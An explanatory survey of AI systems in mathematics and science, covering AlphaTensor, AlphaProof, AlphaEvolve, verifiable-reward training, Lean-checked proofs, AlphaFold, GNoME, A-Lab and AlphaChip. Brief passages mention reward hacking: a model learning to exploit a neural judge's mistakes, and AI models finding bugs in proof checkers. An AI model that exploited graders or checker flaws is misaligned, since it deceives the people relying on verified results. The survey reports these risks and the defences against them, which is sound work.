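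*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog et al., 2022) presented AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. If two 2×2 matrices have entries a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, and their product has entries c₁ to c₄, the multiplication can be written as a three-way table T, with one cell for every combination of an a, a b and a c. A cell contains 1 if its a times its b is one of the terms added to get its c, and 0 otherwise. T has 64 cells, and eight of them contain a 1.

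Each multiplication in a method takes some mixture of the a's, multiplies it by some mixture of the b's and adds the result to some of the c's. Three lists of coefficients, u, v and w, describe these choices. Together they make a table u⊗v⊗w, whose cell (i, j, k) contains uᵢvⱼwₖ. A method with R multiplications is correct exactly when its tables add up to T:

T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R.

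The state of the game is what remains of the table, which starts as T. On each move, the program chooses u, v and w, with whole-number coefficients from −2 to 2, and subtracts the resulting table from what is left. Every move has a reward of −1. When only zeros remain, the game ends and the list of moves gives a provably correct method, with one multiplication per move. The ordinary method scores −8 and Strassen's scores −7. If the program reaches a limit on the number of moves, it loses further points for what is still in the table.

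Good moves can look bad at first. The first multiplication in Strassen's method is (a₁ + a₄) × (b₁ + b₄), and the result is used in both c₁ and c₄. Subtracting it clears two of the eight 1s but puts −1 in six cells that were zero, so the table goes from eight nonzero cells to twelve. A program that only picked moves that reduce the number of nonzero cells would never play this one, so AlphaZero's ability to search ahead was useful.

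The game also had far more possible moves at each turn than chess, with 5⁴⁸ (more than 10³³) for 4×4 matrices. This required a new network design, a way to exploit the problem's symmetries, and artificial training data (Google DeepMind, 2022). The team could make practice puzzles by adding up random moves, then giving the program the total and the moves that produced it. AlphaTensor started with no knowledge of existing methods, rediscovered Strassen's, and then improved on it.

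AlphaTensor's best-known result was a way to multiply 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is applied twice. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For 5×5 matrices, also modulo 2, AlphaTensor reduced the count from 98 to 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from that solution and reduced the count to 95 by a different method. People without access to AlphaTensor could check and improve its answers, which is rarely possible with a policy used in a robot or a hospital.

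*Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, DeepMind's announcement, measures a method's efficiency by the number of steps. This count only approximates speed, because additions and memory also take time. The team therefore ran a version that included measured running time on a particular chip in the reward, and it found methods 10 to 20% faster on that chip than commonly used ones. Someone still had to choose which measure of quality to use, even though the verifier could check whether a method was correct.

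### Sorting a few numbers faster

A year later, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to short routines that sort three, four or five numbers. In the paper's program, AlphaDev, the state is the routine so far and the contents of the processor's memory, and each move adds one processor instruction. The reward depends on whether the routine sorts correctly and how short or fast it is.

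Such small sorting routines are easy to verify. Their instructions only compare and move numbers, so the numbers' order is all that matters. Five numbers can be in 541 different orders, counting ties, and a routine that sorts all of these correctly will sort any five numbers correctly.

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version. The human version computed the smallest of A, B and C, even though an earlier step had ensured that B was no larger than C. AlphaDev's routine computes only the smaller of A and B, which gives the same result, a small saving that programmers had long overlooked.

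When Google DeepMind (2023) introduced AlphaDev, it noted that code of this kind runs trillions of times a day. The new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for short sequences but only about 1.7% faster for more than 250,000 items, because a sorting program splits a long list into small pieces and uses these routines only at the end. Mankowitz and colleagues report that the routines for three, four and five numbers became part of the LLVM project's standard C++ library, which programmers all over the world use. This counts as deployment by the definitions used here, but it was unusually easy to achieve because the product is a few lines of code that an engineer can read, and nobody has to run or trust the neural network that found them.

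### How AlphaProof looks for a proof

A proof is harder to check than a sorting routine because mathematicians write for one another and leave out steps. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began in 2013, is the most popular program among mathematicians for checking proofs this way. De Moura (2025) describes proving theorems in Lean as "an interactive game". The board is a display of what remains to be proved, and the moves are commands called tactics, which might simplify an equation, apply a known theorem or split a claim into cases.

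AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, plays this game much as AlphaZero plays chess:

1. Someone states the problem in Lean's language, which turns it into a starting position.
2. A language model reads the current position, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need.
3. Lean carries out a tactic and returns the new position, or rejects the tactic if it is invalid.
4. A search explores the most promising sequences. When a tactic splits a claim into cases, the proof needs all of them, so the program rates the position by its hardest case.
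5. When nothing remains to be proved, Lean has accepted the proof. The network then trains on the successful steps.

AlphaZero could play endless games against an equally strong opponent by playing itself. Mathematics has no opponent, and few problems had been written in Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by training a version of Gemini to translate ordinary problems into Lean. They turned about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Many were mistranslations but still usable for practice, because a mistranslated problem is a different problem that the program can try to prove or disprove.

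When a problem was too hard, the program could also generate a large number of variants, such as special cases and versions with an extra assumption, and train on them before returning to the original. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* describes this as reinforcement learning at test time. The variants partly filled the role of an opponent in self-play, since the program could solve the easier ones and learn from them.

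At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold (Google DeepMind, 2024). People translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof, which took up to three days over a problem, while students have four and a half hours for three. The two unsolved problems were both in combinatorics. According to Nature Asia (2025), the researchers saw limits in other kinds of difficult problem.

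### AlphaEvolve and the score that replaces a proof

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs without training a policy. An engineer supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate. A Gemini model takes some of the best candidates so far and proposes changes to their code. The system runs and scores the new versions, uses the scores to choose which to keep, and repeats the process.

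Hassabis likens this search through computer code to AlphaGo's search for a good move, and compares one of its results to AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol. That result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method, and it is not restricted to arithmetic modulo 2. The comparison with AlphaGo is fair in that both systems search for options and score them, but this method is more like breeding than self-play.

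Mathematicians then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said an expert might have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it could cover so many areas at once. He also found that the system did better when its instructions included encouragement, though nobody knows why.

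Google uses a short rule written by AlphaEvolve to assign jobs to computers in its data centres. Processors can sit idle when, for example, their computer runs out of memory and no new job fits, and the rule is meant to reduce this waste. Google DeepMind reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve's scores for candidate rules came from a simulator that replayed past workloads, so they were measurements rather than proofs, much like Alibaba's replays of its sales. The team also considered a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, but preferred AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better and engineers could read it, predict its behaviour and fix it.

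### Checked answers in the training of language models

From 2025, automatic checking became a standard part of training general language models, usually under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model gets a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, and writes out its reasoning and a solution. A simple program then compares the answer with the known one or runs the tests, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

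The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the most influential public account in January 2025, with its model R1. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. Training makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the attempt's own reward. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the attempts don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. The problems therefore have to be of roughly the right difficulty, which self-play arranges by itself in chess.

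In one DeepSeek experiment, a model trained only in this way, with no worked examples of reasoning, improved from 16% to 71% on a difficult American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge these answers because the model might learn to exploit that network's mistakes. It also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's but abandoned it, because text has far more possible continuations than a board game and the team could not train a good enough network to evaluate unfinished reasoning.

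The main practice carried over from game-playing programs to language models was learning from one's own attempts, with an exact result at the end. Language models did not use the tree, the opponent or the simulator that predicts each move. The result is also less exact than a win at chess, because a model can reach the right number through two errors that cancel out, and comparing final answers does not show whether the reasoning was sound.

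In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language. Hassabis attributes this to "an approach inspired by AlphaGo" but gives no details. The system didn't need anyone to translate the problems, but at the competition human graders had to mark its proofs, without the automatic judge that AlphaProof had.

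### The results of 2026

An agent from Google DeepMind combined the two approaches. Its language models proposed proof strategies while Lean checked every step, and it solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). Several of the researchers had worked on AlphaTensor or AlphaProof, so the agent's connection to game-playing programs is easy to trace. That connection is much less clear for the year's most famous results.

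In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, The Decoder reported. Erdős proposed in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. Little is public about how the model found it, and none of that information suggests that the model built on game-playing systems.

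By July, somebody using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. A counterexample can be checked by computing the determinant and showing two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the example takes very little time to check, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. The problem is quite similar to AlphaTensor's game, but that doesn't mean Fable solved it by playing a game.

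On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem. The determinant of a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large matrix quickly. The new theorem shows that no method built from additions and multiplications does the same for the permanent. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof shows that an n×n permanent needs at least about

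exp(C × (log n)^(4/3))

operations, for some constant C, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k × log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, the number of operations outgrows every polynomial.

Both proofs first compress the supposed fast method and then use diagonalisation, a very old way of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. This account doesn't explain how the model was trained to do so.

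The next day, OpenAI answered the question behind AlphaTensor's game. A method that multiplies two 4×4 matrices with R multiplications can be applied to blocks within blocks, and the work for an n×n matrix then grows roughly as n raised to the power log₄ R:

| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Exponent | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | 3 | None |
| Strassen's, applied twice | 49 | 2.807 | None |
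| AlphaEvolve's | 48 | 2.792 | Needs complex numbers |
| AlphaTensor's | 47 | 2.777 | Arithmetic modulo 2 |

Mathematicians had already brought the exponent for matrix multiplication down to about 2.371, using theoretical methods too cumbersome for real computers. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI proved the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 9/4, showing in October that 9/4 can be reached and in November that nothing lower can. AlphaTensor could not have produced the November result. It could show that a better method exists by winning its game in fewer moves, but failing to win would not prove that there is no better method. That requires a proof covering all possible methods, which the general models could look for.

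### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would tightly control how the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a complete proof that he had found with Claude.

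Alpöge (2026) gives a fuller account of the method than exists for most of these results. The proof builds on Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the problem. Alpöge steered the work towards a setting in which two ideas from a toy problem could be combined. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline lists mathematical ideas over several weeks and reads like the record of a collaboration, with nothing resembling AlphaProof's search through tactics. Claude may well have learned its skill partly from automatically checked problems, given how common that training is, but this is an inference.

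Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, in 175,187 files. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the four checks that certified it within a day:

1. The statement was the one already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly this statement.
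4. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

One of these checkers verified the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Using several checkers protects against a bug in any one of them. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become so good at finding such bugs that he wrote a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

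### What Lean cannot check

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a plausible attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, but the attempt uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because nobody will ever prove the false statement. It is worse to accidentally add conditions that no number can meet, because the statement is then true only because it applies to no numbers, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

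For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was very small because the statement is short and well studied. Other statements are much longer. Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of a kind of symmetry, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of all the most exotic groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof worked, which is reassuring but circular.

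In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code always covered the main theorem, so this was a problem only for readers who took the presence of Lean code as a guarantee that it did. Xena expected the remaining checks to succeed when somebody did them.

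A correct proof can also leave mathematicians without an explanation. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims that still rest on the Lean code. Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered all of its mathematics, and he expects much shorter versions. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers now use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up with an explanation. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are experienced in formalisation, welcome the new tools but warn that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

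Lean also accepts a trivial theorem as readily as a great one. People at OpenAI chose the problems, and Alpöge praises their good taste. The choice was fairly easy for the results that made headlines, because mathematicians had agreed for decades, and in one case for more than 150 years, that these problems were important. A program that poses its own problems can't rely on such agreement, and no checker yet rewards interesting questions.

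## Proteins, materials and chips, where a measurement stands in for the aim

Volunteers using Lean could certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but nobody can find out that quickly whether a molecule will cure a disease, a crystal will make a better battery, or a chip layout will give a fast chip. Researchers therefore work with proxies, such as the shape of a protein, the energy of a crystal or the length of the wires on a chip. DeepMind's 2017 hopes for cures and new materials rested on the first two. All three proxies suited learning programs well, but they differed enormously in how much work remained to reach the aim.

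### A public archive and a blind contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Hassabis likes to compare the number of shapes a protein could take with the number of possible positions on a Go board. In his conversation with Manyika, he puts the first at about 10³⁰⁰ for an average protein and the second at 10¹⁷⁰ (Hassabis and Manyika). AlphaFold 2 had no opponent, no tree of moves and no reward, so the comparison does not mean that it looked for shapes the way AlphaGo looked for moves.

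AlphaFold starts from a protein's sequence and looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to make up for a change at the other. A neural network combines many such clues and outputs a position for each atom. The developers trained the network by comparing its output with structures that biologists had measured and adjusting it to reduce the error. This training most resembles the first stage of AlphaGo's, when it learned to predict the moves of human experts.

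One step looks a little like self-play. The team had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, then added the predictions it was most confident about to the training data. But unlike a game of Go, this step had no final result to show when a confident prediction was wrong. The network still depended on the measured structures for evidence of what real proteins look like.

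Those structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists have been filling since 1971. Hassabis says the archive held "just about enough data" for AlphaFold to learn from. Few fields have a similar archive, and this one took decades of expensive laboratory work that nobody did with AI in mind.

The field also had an unusually good evaluation signal. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has collected proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out but not yet published. The organisers give out only the sequences, teams send in predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measured shapes. The main score is

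GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. If a prediction places 70% of a protein within one ångström, 90% within two, 96% within four and all of it within eight, it scores 89.

For years the best teams had scored around 40 on the hardest class of proteins. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. Its median score across all the proteins was 92.4, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. These scores are much stronger evidence than Watson's agreement with tumour boards, because the correct answers were measured with instruments and the contestants could not have seen those answers.

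DeepMind then predicted structures for about 200 million proteins and released them for free. Later comparisons with laboratory data showed that even some of AlphaFold's most confident predictions were wrong in ways that would matter to someone designing a drug.

### From a shape to a treatment

To turn a structure into a treatment, researchers need to know which protein to act on, and often nobody does. They also need a molecule that binds to that protein but not to thousands of others. The molecule has to survive digestion, reach the right tissue and not poison the patient. Even then, it may not make sick people better, because the protein may matter less to the disease than researchers thought.

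AlphaFold 2 helps mainly with the second of these steps, and only partly. Hassabis describes its output as a static snapshot, while real proteins move and change shape when something binds to them. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, predicts how pairs of molecules fit together. Hassabis eventually wants to simulate a whole cell, so that researchers could use the laboratory only to confirm results, but he says this will need much better models.

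The psoriasis pill zasocitinib shows how far a good laboratory result can be from a patient's skin. It blocks an enzyme called TYK2, which is involved in inflammation. A drug of this kind should leave a similar enzyme, JAK1, alone. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, Graham Heap of Takeda, the company developing it, compares it with deucravacitinib, a rival that is already on the market:

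| Measure | Zasocitinib | Deucravacitinib |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for TYK2 over JAK1, in binding tests | 1.7 million to 1 | 87 to 1 |
| Estimated daily inhibition of TYK2 in a patient | 91% | 24% |
| Patients with completely clear skin at week 16 | 35% | 14% |

The last row comes from a later trial that compared the two drugs directly, reported in pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The new drug is better on every row, so the proxy ranked the two drugs correctly. But its advantage shrank from about 19,000 times in the test tube to about four times in the estimate for the body and two and a half times in patients. Before the trial's results were reported, Heap warned that the binding experiment did not necessarily show what happens in the body.

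Zasocitinib is also the furthest advanced of the drugs that people describe as designed with AI. The American regulator, the FDA, should decide on it in mid-March 2027. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, and gives these stages for the leading candidates:

| Candidate | Condition | Stage in late 2026 | What the software did |
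|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA review | Helped fit a molecule to a known target |
| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | Phase 3, main results expected in 2029 | Proposed both the target and the molecule |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Phase 3, main results expected from late 2028 | Improved an antibody |

None of this is much evidence about AlphaFold, because Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, identified the drug in 2020, before AlphaFold's database existed. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds with physics-based simulation and machine learning. Its head of research has said he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug".

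Rentosertib is a better test of the larger hope, because Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the target as well as the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The phase 3 trial, which began in September 2026, will follow about 320 patients for a year.

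Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get past an early trial. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, but that this advantage might not last. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a drug is safe, and software that screens out molecules with undesirable properties should help with that. Later trials test whether the drug treats the disease, and most candidates fail there.

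Improving phase 1 alone would do little to raise the share of drugs that pass all three trial phases. By the FDA's general figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25 to 30% pass phase 3, so roughly 6 to 7% pass all three. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 90% and changed nothing else, the total would be 7 to 9%. To make a large difference, AI would have to choose better targets, and researchers only learn how good a target is once patients have taken the drug.

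Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up in 2021 to use this work to develop medicines. In February 2026 the company reported that its design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how proteins bind small molecules. In November it raised $5 billion, described its results so far as preclinical, and said it was driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs (2026)). The company best placed to fulfil the 2017 hope of cures has therefore not yet demonstrated one, but drug development is slow enough that five years without a trial is not a sign of failure.

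### GNoME's score for a crystal

Hassabis's example of a clear objective in nature is minimising a system's free energy. AlphaFold did not do this, but GNoME, DeepMind's system for predicting new crystals, came close.

Chemists have long been able to estimate a crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of calculating how its electrons behave. A compound is stable if no mixture of other substances containing the same atoms has a lower energy. Suppose elements A and B are known to form AB₃, with an energy of −400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom relative to the pure elements, and somebody proposes a new compound, AB. The same atoms could instead form AB₃ with some A left over. Two thirds of the atoms would be in AB₃, so this mixture has an energy of about −267 meV per atom. If AB's calculated energy is −300, it is stable by 33 meV per atom. If it is −250, AB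 should decompose into the mixture.

The lowest energies available at every composition form a boundary called the convex hull, and GNoME's score is a crystal's distance from it. According to a news feature in Nature, a neural network learned from existing DFT results to predict the stability of randomly generated crystals, which it could do far faster than DFT. The team checked the most promising ones with DFT and added the results to the training data, which improved the next round of predictions. This process resembles AlphaZero's training cycle more than anything in AlphaFold does, because the program learned from its own attempts and a computer could score every one.

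In November 2023 DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures and listed about 380,000 of them as stable. They included 52,000 layered compounds similar to graphene and 528 possible conductors of lithium ions for batteries. The team called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". The chemist Anthony Cheetham told Nature that the phrase was "kind of a red rag to a bull".

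### Why a stable crystal may not exist

Cheetham and his colleague Ram Seshadri had gone through samples of the list. Their 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, reports scant evidence of any compounds that are credible, novel and useful all at once. One entry contains so much fluorine that some of it sits in the crystal as loose fluorine molecules. About 42,000 entries, or 11% of the stable list, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so scarce that a ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram. Selecting crystals by their energy does not exclude these elements, because scarcity and danger do not affect a crystal's energy.

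Their most important objection concerns disorder. DFT calculations of this kind describe a crystal at absolute zero, with every element in its own fixed place. Chemists make crystals in furnaces, where similar elements readily swap places. At temperature T, the crystal settles into the state with the lowest free energy,

F = E − TS,

where E is the energy and S the entropy, which is larger when atoms can be arranged in more ways. If two elements share a set of positions at random, half and half, the mixing lowers F by kT × ln 2 for each position, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000°C this comes to about 76 meV. An ordered arrangement that saves 50 meV per position therefore wins at absolute zero and loses in the furnace.

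One of GNoME's predictions places terbium and samarium in separate positions, though their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. The two would almost certainly mix, producing a slight variation on a known crystal. When Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random from the stable list, they found a known related compound for each one.

The chemist Johannes Margraf and his colleagues later trained a model on laboratory measurements to predict which compounds would be disordered. It predicted that 80 to 84% of GNoME's stable crystals would be. That figure is itself a prediction, but Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the leaders of the GNoME work, accepts that many of the ordered structures will probably turn out disordered. He says the tool was mainly meant to point to compounds worth investigating. DeepMind replied that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the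 predicted compounds. This is decent evidence that the score is informative, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the rest and GNoME did not lead to the discovery of compounds that others made independently.

### The robot laboratory

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published on the same day as GNoME, presented A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley that seemed to close the gap between predicting materials and making them. Its software had learned from tens of thousands of papers how chemists make inorganic compounds. The software proposed a recipe, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an instrument measured how the product scattered X-rays. A program then decided whether the target had formed and, if not, adjusted the recipe. In 17 days, the laboratory reportedly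 produced 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, running 21 experiments a day according to Chemistry World.

The evaluation signal here came from the program that read the X-ray patterns. Each crystal gives a characteristic pattern of peaks, and the program adjusted a model of the target until the model's calculated pattern fitted the measured one. A good fit shows that the target could explain the data, but something else could explain them equally well. If two elements have similar numbers of electrons, the X-ray pattern is almost the same whether they are neatly ordered in the crystal or mixed up.

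Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, checked all the claimed products, including two more that A-Lab made with human help, and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered targets. In other cases the fit was poor, or a mixture of known substances explained the pattern better. They were impressed by the robots but thought automatic analysis of these patterns was not yet reliable.

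Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, disagreed. He told Nature that A-Lab had made what it claimed, and that chemists normally count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success. In 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* after analysing the patterns again by hand, with outside reviewers checking the work. The correction confirms the program's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and calls the other four inconclusive. The team removed one further compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials".

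So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The corrected result of 36 out of 57 is a real achievement if the aim was for a robot to make predicted compounds for which it had no recipe. But the correction withdraws most of the original claim that the robot discovered new materials.

### Thirty-four attempts by hand

A test from November 2026 gives a better idea of how well a place on the hull predicts whether a compound can be made. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, melting the ingredients for each together in an electric arc.

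| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure of slightly higher energy | 2 |
| A disordered version or other solid solution | 11 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Something unidentified, but not the predicted structure | 4 |

Of the six in the first row, two were already in the literature and one was a close relative of a known compound. That leaves three new compounds that formed as predicted, or 9%. The databases were not GNoME's, and a compound that fails to form in an arc may form by a gentler route, so the share that can be made could be higher.

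Chemical knowledge seems to greatly improve the odds of making a compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier group that kept to a single well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of the 16 it attempted. Another group, working on sulfides and selenides, made none of 15. Di Gianluca and colleagues' own results also support Margraf's approach. A model from his line of work predicted a chance of disorder of 20% or less for all six successes, and more than 50% for nine of the ten disordered versions of a target. But a low predicted chance of disorder didn't guarantee success, since several of the compounds that broke up into mixtures also had one.

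Even a new compound that has been made is only partway to being a useful material. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) separates four things a study might report: a design, a substance somebody has made, a property somebody has measured, and a confirmed claim. A battery maker would also consider price, safety and how the substance holds up after a thousand charges. GNoME's score covers the design. A project involving Meta looked for porous materials for a specific use, pulling carbon dioxide from the air. It also used a proxy, how strongly a material would bind the gas, and predicted more than 100 candidates. The chemist Berend Smit told Nature that none was viable for the purpose.

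Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, blame scarce data and the difficulty of synthesis, and think AI will help only in combination with chemical insight. Robots can at least help with the scarcity of data. *The Precursor Genome* (2026) is a dataset of how pairs of starting ingredients react when chemists make solids, and a laboratory that runs day and night is well suited to collecting such data, which may prove more useful than the first 41 compounds. For now, GNoME and A-Lab are demonstrations. DeepMind defends its work with examples of compounds that might be of interest, but these are not yet materials in use.

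### Chip layout as a game

The task of Google's chip layout system, now called AlphaChip, is more like a board game than either of the others. A chip block contains up to a few hundred large components, mostly memory, and millions of tiny ones, all connected by wires. Engineers have to place them all, which may take a human team weeks or months for one block.

In June 2021 a team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described their method in *Nature*. A policy places the large components one at a time on a grid, as a player places stones, and a conventional algorithm then fits in the small ones. The policy gets no reward until the layout is complete. It then receives

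R = −(wire length) − λ × (congestion) − γ × (density),

where congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space, density measures how tightly components crowd together, and λ and γ are weights that the developers choose. The program estimates wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around each group of connected points and adding its width to its height. For points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6), that gives 3 + 5 = 8.

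Customers want a chip to be fast and use little power, but to measure these for a given layout, engineers have to run it through commercial design software, which can take a day or more. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of layouts, so it needs a reward that a computer can calculate quickly, such as one based on wire length. The team trained the policy on earlier Google chips first, so that it would not have to learn each new block from scratch. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all the main measures, and that Google had used it for its next AI chip.

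### The dispute over AlphaChip

Specialists soon questioned whether reinforcement learning had produced the results. The traditional alternative, simulated annealing, starts with any layout and makes random changes to it. It keeps the changes that help and also accepts some that hurt, but less often as it goes on. A second group inside Google argued in a report that annealing did at least as well. Google declined to publish the report, saying it did not meet the company's standards.

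Andrew Kahng, a chip design expert at the University of California, San Diego, had written an admiring commentary on the *Nature* paper. His group later tried to reproduce its method. Google had released much of the code but not its own chip designs, so the group rebuilt the missing parts and tested the method on public designs. In 2023 they reported that annealing usually scored better on Google's own reward, and that human experts and commercial software usually produced better finished layouts. They also found that among layouts with good rewards, a still better reward was a poor predictor of the finished layout's speed and power use. If this holds generally, it is the most damaging finding, because it would apply to any program that optimised the same proxy.

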